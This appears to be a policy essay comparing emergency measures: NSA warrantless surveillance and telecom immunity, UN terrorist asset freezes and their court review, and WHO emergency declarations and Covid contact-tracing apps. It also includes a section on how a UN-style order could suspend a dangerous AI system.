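The threat was real, and the watchdog for the office that prepared the later assessments found the office's process reasonable. But the memos mostly addressed whether al-Qaeda was still dangerous, which nobody doubted. They were a poor test of whether the surveillance helped or whether a milder measure would be enough. An official could keep renewing the programme on that basis for as long as al-Qaeda existed.

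The legal review was worse. Until May 2003, John Yoo was the only lawyer who knew about the programme in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive on what the law permits. Even his superior did not know. Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the first authorisation on the day he learned of the programme. Yoo argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to conduct searches for national security. He mentioned neither the Supreme Court's leading case on presidential power in war nor the 15-day rule, which suggests that Congress meant FISA to apply in wartime. He also described some of the surveillance inaccurately, so his opinions did not cover all of what the NSA was doing. The Justice Department's inspector general called the reliance on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate".

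The NSA's lawyers thought the programme legal, but they could not read Yoo's opinion. When the agency's general counsel asked for it, Addington refused but read him a few paragraphs over the phone. According to emptywheel's *Stellar Wind and the Intelligence Oversight Board Reports*, a national security blog post, the NSA's inspector general did not learn of the programme until August 2002. Most operational staff could not see the authorisation they were carrying out, and the inspector general later blamed this for two early breaches of it.

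The secrecy restrictions mostly excluded the people whose job was to object, and still left many people with access. By January 2007 the NSA had cleared more than 3,000 people for the program, of whom 64 worked at the Justice Department outside the FBI.

Congress and the surveillance court had little chance to act as a check. Officials briefed four members of Congress in October 2001, but only 17 of about 49 briefings took place before *The New York Times* exposed part of the programme in December 2005. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director until 2005, recalled that nobody in these meetings told him to stop. The surveillance court's presiding judge knew about the programme from January 2002, but the other judges did not until 2006. The court never ruled on the programme's legality because the government never brought it a case that raised the question.

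### The Justice Department's objection in March 2004

New staff provided the most effective check. When Yoo left, Patrick Philbin took over his role and persuaded Addington to let Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, into the programme. Philbin and Goldsmith read Yoo's opinions and became alarmed. By early March 2004 they and the deputy attorney general, James Comey, had concluded that part of the programme had no legal basis. The NSA draft identifies that part as the bulk collection of internet metadata.

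Comey was acting attorney general because Ashcroft was in intensive care, and he refused to certify a renewal of the authorisation, which was about to expire. On 10 March Bush sent his chief of staff and Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, to Ashcroft's hospital room with the document. Ashcroft told them that he shared the legal concerns and that Comey was now the attorney general. Bush renewed the programme the next morning, with Gonzales certifying it instead. Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign. Bush spoke to Comey and Mueller on 12 March, and within a week he agreed to change the programme. The NSA stopped collecting internet metadata in bulk on 26 March.

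The White House had also briefed eight congressional leaders on the afternoon before the hospital visit, without inviting anyone from the Justice Department. Gonzales said the leaders agreed the programme should continue, but three of them later denied this. Hayden cited their support as one of his reasons for carrying on without the attorney general's signature. Officials can use a one-sided secret briefing to protect themselves even when it leaves legislators poorly informed.

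The objection succeeded because several senior people were ready to resign at once, which would have been hard to explain in an election year. A law cannot easily provide for that. The objection also depended on Philbin getting Goldsmith cleared, when Goldsmith's predecessor never had been. It changed less than the threatened resignations suggest. The gain was a judge's supervision, but in July 2004 the surveillance court approved essentially the same collection, with limits on which data links the NSA could use and how many people could see the results.

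### Companies that refused or asked questions

Several companies were more careful than the Justice Department had been. One internet company asked for a letter from the attorney general and, according to the NSA's general counsel, declined to participate because it feared lawsuits. Another wanted to consult an outside lawyer, and the NSA dropped its request rather than tell one more person about the program. At a third, the chief executive agreed to supply call records to help protect the 2002 Winter Olympics, but the company's general counsel eventually decided against cooperating.

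In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that the telephone company Qwest had refused to hand over customers' call records without a court order. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive, confirmed that Nacchio had refused the government's request. The NSA draft labels companies only with letters, so it does not show whether Qwest was one of them.

The companies that took part asked less of the government. In June 2003, one requested a written legal opinion and an instruction to comply. Attorney General Ashcroft sent a letter containing both that August, the same month Philbin began warning him about Yoo's work. In March 2004, the companies received a letter that cited the president's counsel instead of the attorney general. The change was a visible sign that something had gone wrong, but the three main companies kept supplying call content.

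Publicity had more effect. After the *Times* story, one company worried about its liability if it handed over phone records without being legally compelled to. The NSA's general counsel credits this concern with moving the phone records programme under a court order in 2006, months after the story, a change nobody inside the government had achieved in the previous four years.

### The lawsuits and the immunity of 2008

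Customers sued as soon as the programme became public. In the best-known case, against AT&T, the government asked Judge Vaughn Walker to dismiss the suit under the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court when disclosure would harm national security. AT&T claimed immunity. Walker rejected both arguments in July 2006, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hepting v. AT&T*. By October 2007 courts had gathered before him more than forty suits that together sought hundreds of billions of dollars.

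In July 2008 Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which required courts to dismiss these suits if the attorney general certified that the company had not helped, or that it had acted on a written assurance that the president had authorised the programme and that it was lawful. The attorney general filed the certification that September, and Walker dismissed the claims against the companies on 3 June 2009, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation*.

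The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2007* (2007), a report on an earlier version of the bill, sets out the case for immunity. The committee thought that companies had acted in good faith when they relied on written assurances from senior officials, just after a terrorist attack, that a request was lawful. If such companies faced ruinous lawsuits, others might refuse lawful requests in the next crisis or insist on going to court first. Secrecy also prevented companies from defending themselves, because a company with a valid court order could not produce it, and one that had never taken part could not prove that it hadn't.

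Opponents replied that immunity would remove a company's reason to check. The committee partly agreed, writing that companies have an "unparalleled ability" to insist on proper paperwork because the government has to go through them. It therefore limited the immunity to past conduct and called it a one-time response. But a company in the next emergency may reasonably expect Congress to grant immunity again. The test for immunity was also easy to meet, because a letter was enough even if the company had asked no questions about it. Companies that had refused on legal grounds received no benefit for doing so.

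A better option was to let the suits continue so that courts could rule on whether the programme was legal. One senator supported amendments to do this in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2008). One amendment, which the Senate voted down, would have made the government the defendant in place of the companies. That would have protected a company that trusted an official letter while still giving its customers a hearing.

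The customers appealed, arguing that Congress had given the attorney general too much power to decide which cases would end. In December 2011 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity, partly because people could still sue the government. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Suits against the government also failed. An Islamic charity won a ruling in 2010 that the NSA had wiretapped it illegally, but the Ninth Circuit overturned it in 2012 because Congress had not clearly allowed such claims for damages. Another suit lasted until 2022 and failed because the evidence was secret. The courts never gave a final ruling on whether the programme was legal, and no customer won compensation that survived appeal.

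### What the telephone records were worth

Officials always said that the surveillance saved lives. Hayden told the inspectors general that the programme was extremely valuable and gave examples of plots and investigations where it had helped. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the programme "generally played a limited role" in the FBI's counterterrorism work, and that most of the leads had nothing to do with terrorism. The CIA's inspector general could not reach a conclusion, because the agency had not routinely recorded whether the reports were useful. Some CIA officers complained that too few working-level staff had access to the material for it to be used properly.

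The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, published a more thorough evaluation in January 2014, after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the phone records programme was still running under court orders. The Board examined classified files on the cases that officials cited as successes. It found no instance in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation into a threat to the United States. In one case the records had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, but he was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might well have found him without them. The Board also concluded, by three votes to two, that the law did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it.

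Under the cost test for suspension orders, the Board's finding would put the share of the loss that the programme prevented close to zero. If that is right, even a very grave threat could not justify keeping records of nearly everyone's calls. Defenders could answer that the programme reassured them when it found nothing. The NSA's deputy director had valued the confidence that somebody was watching the gap between foreign and domestic intelligence. But this argument would justify almost any collection of data.

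Congress ended bulk collection in the USA Freedom Act of 2015. Phone companies kept the records instead, and the NSA needed a court order to obtain those connected to a particular number or other specific search term. The act also let the court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government. Under this narrower system, the NSA still received records it had no right to. It deleted three years' worth of records in 2018 and shut the programme down in 2019. Governments could draw on this experience when they turned to phone data again during Covid-19.

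### The Board and section 702 in 2026

The Board has since lost much of its independence. President Donald Trump removed its Democratic members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum. Two of them sued, and James (2026) writes in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that he fired them without cause. In November 2026, their lawyer told an appeals court that Congress had shown it wanted an independent Board by moving it out of the president's executive office, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*. The Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision earlier that year makes their case harder. It expanded the president's power to remove executive officials, with few exceptions, according to Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*. A reviewer whom the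 president can dismiss at will is unlikely to publish another report like the one from 2014.

The wiretapping part of Bush's programme continues under section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008. It lets the government collect foreigners' communications abroad from American companies without individual warrants, under rules that the surveillance court approves each year. The inspectors general noted that the 2008 law gave the government broader powers over international communications than Bush had claimed for the part of the programme he acknowledged. The Board, which had strongly criticised the phone records programme, found section 702 valuable in its July 2014 review. The main objection is that the collection also catches Americans' messages, which officials can search without a warrant. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA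 Surveillance?* describes an unpublished court ruling that criticised agencies for using filtering tools to search Americans' data without logging the searches, which kept those searches out of any audit.

Section 702's sunset clause finally took effect on 12 June 2026 because Congress could not agree on a renewal, but collection continued. The court had approved another year of surveillance in March, and the law lets such an approval run its course. *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a November newsletter from Banner and Backbone, gives the end date as 17 March 2027 and reports that the director of national intelligence had seen no substantial decline in collection. A deadline that allows nine more months of surveillance puts little immediate pressure on the government, though it gives Congress time to argue. In November, Congress was still divided over whether to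 put the renewal into the annual defence bill and whether to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

The companies are again one of the less predictable checks on surveillance. Before the lapse, some carriers warned that they might stop collecting data for fear of liability, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026). This suggests that the 2008 immunity did not remove their reason to act as a check, as critics had feared it would. They must still comply by law while the court's approval lasts, but McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) notes that they could challenge the demands in court. People on both sides expect such a challenge to fail. Even so, a company that receives a section 702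 demand can bring it before a judge, whereas the companies that received the 2001 letters had no order to challenge.

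## UN asset freezes: orders passed from the Security Council to states and banks

After the attacks that led to the NSA's surveillance programme, the United Nations greatly expanded a list of suspected terrorists whose money every state must freeze. This measure was public and applied almost everywhere, whereas the NSA's programme relied on secret letters from one government to a handful of companies. A committee of the UN Security Council adds a name, states give the listing legal force, and banks block the accounts. This is probably the best working example of an international body imposing a compulsory measure that private companies carry out. For years, however, people on the list could find no court willing to examine whether they belonged there. Lawsuits in Europe and a new UN office, the Ombudsperson, have partly corrected this, though a review still takes about a year.

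### How a name gets from New York to a bank

The Council's authority comes from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Under Article 39, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and the Charter lets the Council decide what counts as one. Article 41 then allows measures short of armed force, such as interrupting trade or communications. Article 25 obliges member states to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 puts their duties under the Charter above their duties under other treaties. A decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

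In October 1999 the Council passed Resolution 1267, which ordered states to freeze the funds of the Taliban, who were sheltering Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan. Later resolutions extended the freeze to bin Laden's associates anywhere in the world and, in 2015, to Islamic State. (The Taliban have had a separate list since 2011.) People on the list also face a travel ban. Their entries have no sunset clause, so a name stays on the list until somebody acts to remove it.

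A state proposes a name, often based on intelligence it won't share in full. The committee has one member from each of the fifteen Council states, and the name goes on the list if none of them objects, normally within ten working days. The committee can list people for association with al-Qaeda or Islamic State even if they haven't been charged with a crime. The UN then publishes a summary of the reasons and, within three working days, notifies the states where the person lives and holds nationality, according to the Charity & Security Network, which helps charities deal with sanctions.

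National law sets the penalty for violating a freeze. The United States relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), while the EU issues a regulation that binds banks in every member state. Freezes need to take effect quickly because a suspect can move money in minutes. The UN emails governments each change to the sanctions list, and in an October notice the Security Council committee encouraged them to allow action based on the email itself (UN Security Council, 2025). Each bank checks its customers against the list, blocks any match and reports it. A government may still release frozen money for food, rent, medicine and legal fees if the committee does not object.

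Each level of this chain could say that the decision belonged to another, since banks were obeying national law and governments were obeying the Council. Khalaf Al-Dulimi, whom the UN had identified as the finance chief of Saddam Hussein's intelligence services, challenged the freezing of his Swiss assets under a separate list. According to the American Society of International Law, the Swiss courts dismissed his case because Article 25 bound the government. The UN has immunity from lawsuits in national courts. Until 2006, a listed person could not even petition the committee directly and had to persuade a government to do so. Removal then needed the consent of every member, so a state on the committee could block the removal of a name it had proposed.

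Being listed had severe consequences for people who faced no charges. The National's *UN appoints arbiter for blameless caught on anti-terror watch list* describes Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian listed in 2006, who could not board a plane or open a bank account.

### Kadi's two victories

Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, did most to close this gap. The committee listed him in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets within days. He denied any link to terrorism and sued in the EU courts. In 2005 the EU's lower court refused to review the case fully, reasoning that a review of the EU regulation would also be a review of the Security Council decision behind it. The court said it could review that decision only for breaches of the most basic rules of international law, such as the ban on torture, and it found none.

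In September 2008 the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned that judgment. It reasoned that a regulation is an EU act even when it copies a UN list, and that EU courts must test every EU act against fundamental rights. Annulling the regulation would leave the Council's resolution binding in international law. The Court accepted that the EU could not warn Kadi before freezing his money, because he might have moved it. But it held that the EU had to give him its reasons at the time or soon afterwards and let him answer them, and that the EU had done neither in seven years.

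Even so, Kadi did not get his money back. The Court left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could supply its reasons, as Agence Europe's *Council must explain grounds for inclusions on list of persons and organisations* (2008) reported. The UN committee then released a summary of its case, which centred on Kadi's role as founder and director of a charity, the Muwafaq Foundation, according to *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K’s trial*, a post on the Italian legal blog Diritti Comparati. The European Commission sent him the summary, read his reply and kept him on the list. He sued again and won in the lower court in 2010. The Commission, the EU Council and the United Kingdom appealed.

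The Court of Justice dismissed their appeals in July 2013 and set a stricter requirement. The authority imposing a freeze must now be able to support at least one sufficiently serious reason with evidence. If the evidence is secret, the authority may show it to the judges without giving all of it to the listed person, but the judges ignore any reason the authority cannot substantiate. *Commission v. Kadi*, a note on the case, reports that most of the reasons against Kadi were detailed enough for him to answer, but that the EU produced nothing to prove them. *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (2013), a post on the lawyers' blog European Sanctions, explains that the EU could not have done so because the Commission held only the UN's summary.

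The 2013 requirement is much harder to meet than the one from 2008. Any authority can pass on a summary and read the reply, as the 2008 rule required, but the evidence needed since 2013 usually belongs to the state that proposed the name. That state must now share it or accept that the freeze may fail throughout the EU. The Court's legal adviser, Yves Bot, had recommended a lighter review for this reason. The stricter rule still seems right, because without it Kadi would have had a hearing at which nobody had to prove the allegations against him. It didn't make much difference to him, since the UN committee had already delisted him in October 2012 after an Ombudsperson's review.

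### Nada and Al-Dulimi

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases from a wider group of countries, faced the same problem in a case against Switzerland. Youssef Nada, a businessman of about eighty, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of 1.6 square kilometres surrounded by Swiss territory. The UN committee listed him in 2001. A Swiss rule enforcing the UN travel ban then confined him to the enclave for nearly seven years, according to Monckton Chambers' *Implementation of UN Sanctions must respect human rights* (2012). Nobody made specific allegations against him or gave him a hearing. Swiss prosecutors dropped their investigation in 2005, but the government did not tell the UN committee until 2009, shortly before the committee removed him from its list.

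In 2012 the Court ruled unanimously that Switzerland had violated Nada's right to private and family life and his right to an effective remedy. The main issue was whether Switzerland had any choice. JUSTICE's *Nada v Switzerland* reports that the judges found it had "limited but nevertheless real" freedom in how it carried out the resolution. For example, it could have done more to let Nada, an old man, travel for medical care. A state must therefore still look for the mildest way to carry out a UN order.

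Al-Dulimi's case reached the same Court over a 2003 resolution that required states to freeze the assets of Saddam's former officials and transfer them to a fund for Iraq. In 2016 the Court found, by 15 votes to 2, that he had not had a fair hearing. European Sanctions' *ECHR says Switzerland sanctions violated right to fair hearing* (2016) explains that the Swiss judges had only checked that his name was on the UN list, when they should also have made sure that the listing was not arbitrary. This test is less demanding than the EU rule, under which the authority has to prove a reason. The Court dismissed his claim for damages (European Court of Human Rights, *Case of Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland*, 2016).

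### Do regional courts weaken the Security Council?

An asset freeze works best if every state applies it, since a suspect will move money to wherever a court has lifted it. If European judges can set aside the EU's version of a UN order, judges in Russia or China can claim the same right, perhaps with less concern for evidence. States also agreed in Article 103 of the UN Charter to put their Charter obligations first. On this view, the courts let governments obey only the Council decisions that their own courts accept.

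Some judges who heard the cases shared part of this worry. The *Joint Concurring Opinion of Judges Bratza, Nicolaou and Yudkivska* (2012) agreed that Switzerland had violated Nada's rights but expressed "considerable doubts" that the resolutions left it any latitude. A blunter dissenting opinion in Al-Dulimi's case, published by the European Court of Human Rights, accepted that the majority's way of reading resolutions was arguable in Nada's case but considered that it went too far in Al-Dulimi's, where the Council had told states plainly what to do. This objection has some merit, because a court that always finds room for rights in the wording never has to admit that it is disobeying the Council.

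The courts' defenders reply that the judges never annulled a Council resolution, only the regional or national measures that carried it out. They also point out that the Council created the Ombudsperson fifteen months after the first Kadi judgment and strengthened the office in 2011, after the EU's lower court had ruled for Kadi again. The timing doesn't prove that the judges caused the reforms, but the permanent members had shown little interest in independent review before then. A list that includes people for no good reason also loses support among the banks and governments that have to enforce it. On balance, the rulings seem to have made the freezes easier to defend. The case for court review is weaker when a danger spreads in hours, because one country that lifts an order too early could undo it for everyone.

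### The Ombudsperson

Resolution 1904 created the Ombudsperson in December 2009 to review requests for removal from the list. Lang (2021), in *Non-judicial adjudication in International Law*, concludes from the negotiations that a court was never a realistic option. A petitioner needs neither a lawyer nor a special form. The Ombudsperson spends four to six months collecting information from states, then two to four months in dialogue with the petitioner, usually including an in-person interview. The Ombudsperson considers whether the listing has a reasonable and credible basis now, so someone who has left al-Qaeda can succeed even if the original listing was justified.

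The Ombudsperson cannot force a state to hand over its evidence. By September 2024 the office had 22 agreements or arrangements for seeing classified material, according to its *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024). But in the two cases it had completed over the previous six months, seven states had not replied.

At first the Ombudsperson could only set out the arguments for the committee. Since 2011 a recommendation to delist has taken effect after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agree to reject it. If they disagree, any member may refer the case to the full Council, where the permanent members have a veto, and the freeze continues until the Council decides. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping a name on the list, it stays. Neither the committee nor the Council overrode a recommendation during the five years that Kimberly Prost, the first Ombudsperson, served.

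This reverses the default, much as Pennsylvania's 21-day limit did for governors. Before 2011 one state on the committee could keep a person on the list, but now it takes all fifteen, or a referral that the state would have to defend before the Council. Lionel Dumont's petition, for example, reached the committee on 28 December 2023. The Ombudsperson presented the report on 23 December 2024, and the committee removed him 60 days later, on 21 February 2025.

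According to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025), the office had accepted 112 petitions by 28 March 2025. The committee had decided 105 through the full procedure, granting 72 and refusing 33. As a result, 67 people and 28 organisations had come off the list. The 69% success rate suggests that the committee had been keeping many names on the list without a good current reason, although people with strong cases are probably more likely to apply. The number of petitions is small for fifteen years, and Richard Malanjum, the Ombudsperson at the time, thought that many listed people didn't know the procedure existed.

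The office is fragile. Malanjum worked on a consultant's contract that depended on budget approval, and in March 2025 he gave notice that he would resign that October. In the months before, a shortage of travel money forced him to postpone an interview, and slow translation delayed decisions. Petitioners receive only a redacted version of the report on their case.

Only people on the al-Qaeda and Islamic State list can use the Ombudsperson. *Enhancing the legitimacy of UN Security Council sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026) points out that most names are on other lists. People on those lists have to rely on a weaker procedure, the Focal Point.

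The committee's own reviews do not replace a sunset clause either. In May 2026 the committee removed seven entries, including that of a man reportedly killed by a drone in October 2012, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026). It had reviewed his entry in 2021 and kept it. The Council can move faster when its members have a political reason. In November 2025 it passed a resolution removing Syria's new president and interior minister from the list, according to Sanctions Monitoring Board's *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime*.

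### Banks that do more than the order requires

A bank risks a fine and a scandal if it misses a listed customer, but usually loses only a small account if it turns away an innocent one. Suppose an account earns a bank $100 a year, and the bank sees one chance in 100,000 that keeping it will lead to a $50 million penalty. The expected penalty is $500, so the bank gains by closing the account even though the customer is almost certainly innocent. Actual penalties can be much larger. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay nearly $9 billion for breaking American sanctions. By contrast, EU law protects a bank from liability for freezing an account in good faith, unless the bank was negligent.

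The list makes mistakes likely. The entry for the man killed in 2012 gave two possible birth years, birthplaces in two countries and several aliases. A cautious bank may block anyone whose details resemble such an entry, and those customers cannot go to the Ombudsperson because they aren't on the list.

Charities have suffered most visibly, because they send money to places where listed groups operate. *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (Eckert, Guinane and Hall, 2017) surveyed American charities that work abroad and found that two-thirds had trouble with banking, such as delayed transfers and closed accounts. Much of this trouble comes from national sanctions and anti-money-laundering rules as well as the UN's list, and banks rarely explain which rule prompted their decision.

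In December 2022 the Council adopted Resolution 2664, which exempts humanitarian work from its asset freezes. The UN, the Red Cross and many aid groups may now make payments needed for relief or basic human needs without asking permission, even if some money reaches a listed person. For the al-Qaeda and Islamic State list, the exemption initially lasted two years, and the Council made it permanent in December 2024. The exemption removes one legal risk, but it doesn't require banks to accept charities as customers or override stricter national laws. It came 23 years after the first freeze, by which time banks had built their habits and software around refusing.

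### Applying the model to an AI system

The Council's existing powers probably allow it to order states to suspend a dangerous AI system. It has treated non-military dangers as threats to the peace, including the Ebola epidemic of 2014, and Article 41 expressly covers communications. For sanctions, states have already passed the necessary laws, and banks know whose instructions to follow and what to do. An AI order would need similar preparation, and governments could make arrangements with data centres in advance.

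The veto would be a greater obstacle. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and either government could block an order against its own companies. The Council would be most useful against a system that no permanent member wanted to protect. International bodies proposed for AI emergencies would need another way to deal with the other systems. Ten working days to consider a name would also be far too long, so the Council would have to authorize somebody to act first and seek its approval afterwards.

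Kadi's case offers a workable sequence for such an order. The target gets no warning, but is then given reasons and a chance to reply, and a judge can test the evidence. This review would have to take days instead of years. An authority that switched off a model in Europe based on another country's claims would also face the problem that defeated the Commission, because a developer abroad might hold all the evidence. An international order should therefore include enough evidence for a local court to examine.

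An AI model would be harder to identify than a person, because a small change to its weights produces a file that no longer matches the original but may behave the same way. A data centre that feared a penalty might block every customer running a similar model, just as banks close accounts to avoid penalties. An AI order would need a technical test of what it covers, and some protection for companies that apply the test honestly and leave other customers connected.

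An asset freeze targets a person or organisation, whereas shutting down an AI system affects everyone who uses it. Sanctions can also affect a service with a large audience, as EU sanctions on Russian broadcasters did, but only the listed person or organisation can apply to the Ombudsperson. Hospitals and other essential users of an AI system would need a way to apply for exemptions, though it would be better to write exemptions into the order from the start. The Council took more than two decades to do this for humanitarian aid.

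Governments can also undo an asset freeze more easily than the effects of shutting down or deleting an AI system. They can return frozen money, though they cannot make up for the years its owner went without it. The transfer of assets in Al-Dulimi's case was harder to undo than a freeze. Governments cannot reverse deaths caused by a shutdown or recover a model's weights after deleting every copy. An emergency order should therefore normally suspend a system and leave any deletion to a separate decision with fuller review, unless keeping a copy is itself too dangerous.

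The 60-day rule would need the most adjustment. It protects listed people because a single state can stop the committee from keeping them on the list after the reviewer recommends removing them. For a dangerous AI system, the same rule would let the developer's home government end a shutdown that the fourteen other states considered necessary. A large majority, such as twelve of the fifteen states, would be a better threshold for continuing the order against the reviewer's advice.

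## Covid-19: the WHO's emergency declaration and phone tracking

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, can declare an international emergency within days, but its declaration compels nobody, whereas the Security Council can order every state to freeze a bank account. During Covid-19, governments imposed the compulsory measures themselves, and several used mobile phones to find people who had been near an infected person. England and Wales had a voluntary app that kept most of its data on users' phones. Singapore's app could pass records of people's contacts to a government server, and Israel searched a secret counter-terrorism database. Of the three systems, the app in England and Wales protected its users best and has the strongest evidence of benefit, but Apple and Google, which are not accountable to voters, set its main limits.

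### How the WHO declares an emergency

The procedure comes from the International Health Regulations, a treaty that WHO members revised in 2005 and that binds almost every state. A government that detects an outbreak must assess it and notify the WHO within 24 hours if the outbreak meets two of four criteria: it seriously affects public health, it is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread abroad, or there is a significant risk that it will lead to restrictions on travel or trade. States must also name a national contact point and maintain basic surveillance and response capacity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*.

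Governments have a reason to keep quiet about an outbreak, because other countries may close their borders to them. The Regulations therefore let WHO staff follow up unofficial reports and ask the government to verify them. The WHO first heard of the outbreak in Wuhan this way, after the city's health commission posted a public notice on 31 December 2019.

The WHO's director-general then convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts to advise on whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The committee can also propose temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers. The director-general makes the final decision, according to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020).

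The WHO's Emergency Committee first met on Covid-19 on 22 January 2020 and could not agree on whether an emergency should be declared. Its chair, Didier Houssin, told reporters that half of its members wanted a declaration, according to Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020). The committee met again the next day, when China had confirmed 557 cases. WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) records the members' "divergent views" and their suggestion to reconvene within days. The Star's *WHO says 'too early' to declare outbreak in China a global emergency* (2020) reported that Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the director-general, cited the split when he announced that he would not declare an emergency yet. Four Chinese cities were locking down that day. The committee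 reconvened on 30 January, and Tedros declared the emergency that evening.

The members may have hesitated partly because their only options were to declare an emergency or not. The WHO criticised the "restrictive binary nature" of the declaration and asked for a more graduated system, in a statement quoted by the trade website Pharmaceutical Technology.

Recommendations expire after three months unless the director-general renews them, and states may ignore them or go further. A nonbinding declaration needs fewer safeguards, which probably explains why states let one official make it, but it also achieves less. Many governments took drastic action only in March 2020, around the time Tedros began calling the outbreak a pandemic, a word that then had no legal effect under the Regulations. Some proposals for AI emergencies would copy the committee, and they would have the same weakness unless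 national laws gave a declaration legal effect.

### Rights clauses, the 2024 amendments and the Pandemic Agreement

Article 3 of the Regulations requires states to carry them out with full respect for people's dignity, human rights and fundamental freedoms. Article 43 lets a state take stricter measures than the WHO recommends, but only if they are no more intrusive than reasonable alternatives. If the measures significantly disrupt international travel or trade, the state must send the WHO its reasons within 48 hours.

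Article 45 comes closest to a rule for phone tracking. Governments may process personal data when this is essential for managing a health risk, but they may not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose, collect more than they need or keep it longer than necessary. But the article applies to information that a state receives from another state or from the WHO. The same limits on data that a government gathered from its own population had to come from national law. The Regulations also give individuals no court or complaints body to turn to.

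In June 2024 WHO members amended the Regulations to add a second level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The Council of the EU's *International Health Regulations (2005)* defines it as an international health emergency in which a communicable disease has spread widely or is at high risk of doing so, with further conditions about overwhelmed health systems and social disruption. The director-general can therefore declare one before the disease has spread widely. But the new level is above the old one, so a committee divided over early evidence would face the same choice as in January 2020.

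Amendments bind every state that does not reject them by a deadline, so the WHO need not wait for nearly 200 ratifications. These took effect for most countries in September 2025. The United States was the most prominent state to reject them, citing national sovereignty, though the WHO's recommendations remain advisory under the new text. The United States also says it left the organisation on 22 January 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article in Rebel News, a partisan Canadian outlet. Canada accepted the amendments, which came into force there in May 2026.

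A separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, is not yet in force. The WHO's members adopted it on 20 May 2025 but left one annex for later, and no state can sign until they finish it. The annex would have countries share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests in a pandemic (Gazeta News' *Pandemias*, 2026). African states want governments to keep control of the samples and data, and manufacturers to sign contracts before using them (UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*). Negotiators missed their deadline of May 2026. After two more weeks of talks in November, they reaffirmed a new target of May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

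The agreement would not have governed phone tracking or lockdowns. Rebel News, which opposes the agreement, acknowledges that Article 22 gives the WHO no power to impose lockdowns or vaccination.

### Apple and Google's conditions

A contact-tracing app uses Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, to record which phones have been close together. In a centralised design, an infected user's phone uploads its list of contacts, and a government server identifies whom to warn. In a decentralised design, phones exchange random codes that change every few minutes. An infected user's phone publishes only the codes it sent out, and every other phone checks its own records for those codes, so the health authority never learns who met whom.

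In April 2020 Apple and Google, whose software runs almost every smartphone, announced a shared decentralised system. Only public health authorities could use it, generally with one app per country. The apps needed users' consent and could not collect their location or use the data for advertising.

A government could build its own app outside this system, but iPhones restrict what ordinary apps can do with Bluetooth while another app is on the screen. Singapore launched the first national app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. *Best Practice Guidance for Digital Contact Tracing Apps* reports that iPhone users had to keep it open and that it drained their batteries. The Singapore government's *Digital tools for effective contact tracing*, published by Smart Nation, describes the problem as a feature of the iPhone's operating system that app design could not reliably overcome. In June 2020 Singapore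 decided against joining the Apple-Google system, and it later handed out small Bluetooth tokens that people could carry instead of a phone.

Larger countries had no more leverage. Germany gave up its plan for a central server in April 2020. The United Kingdom tested a centralised app on the Isle of Wight, found that it missed most iPhones, and switched to the Apple-Google system in June. France asked Apple to relax its restrictions and launched a centralised app after Apple refused. The app sent 14 warnings in about three weeks, when few people were using it and France had few infections.

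The argument for the two companies' limit is that officials cannot misuse a list that does not exist. The limit worked in every country that used the system, including those whose courts or data protection laws would have offered little protection. If Apple had opened up Bluetooth for France, it would have struggled to refuse a government that wanted to trace dissidents. Telephone companies could have applied similar pressure in 2001, but the largest ones gave the NSA what it asked for.

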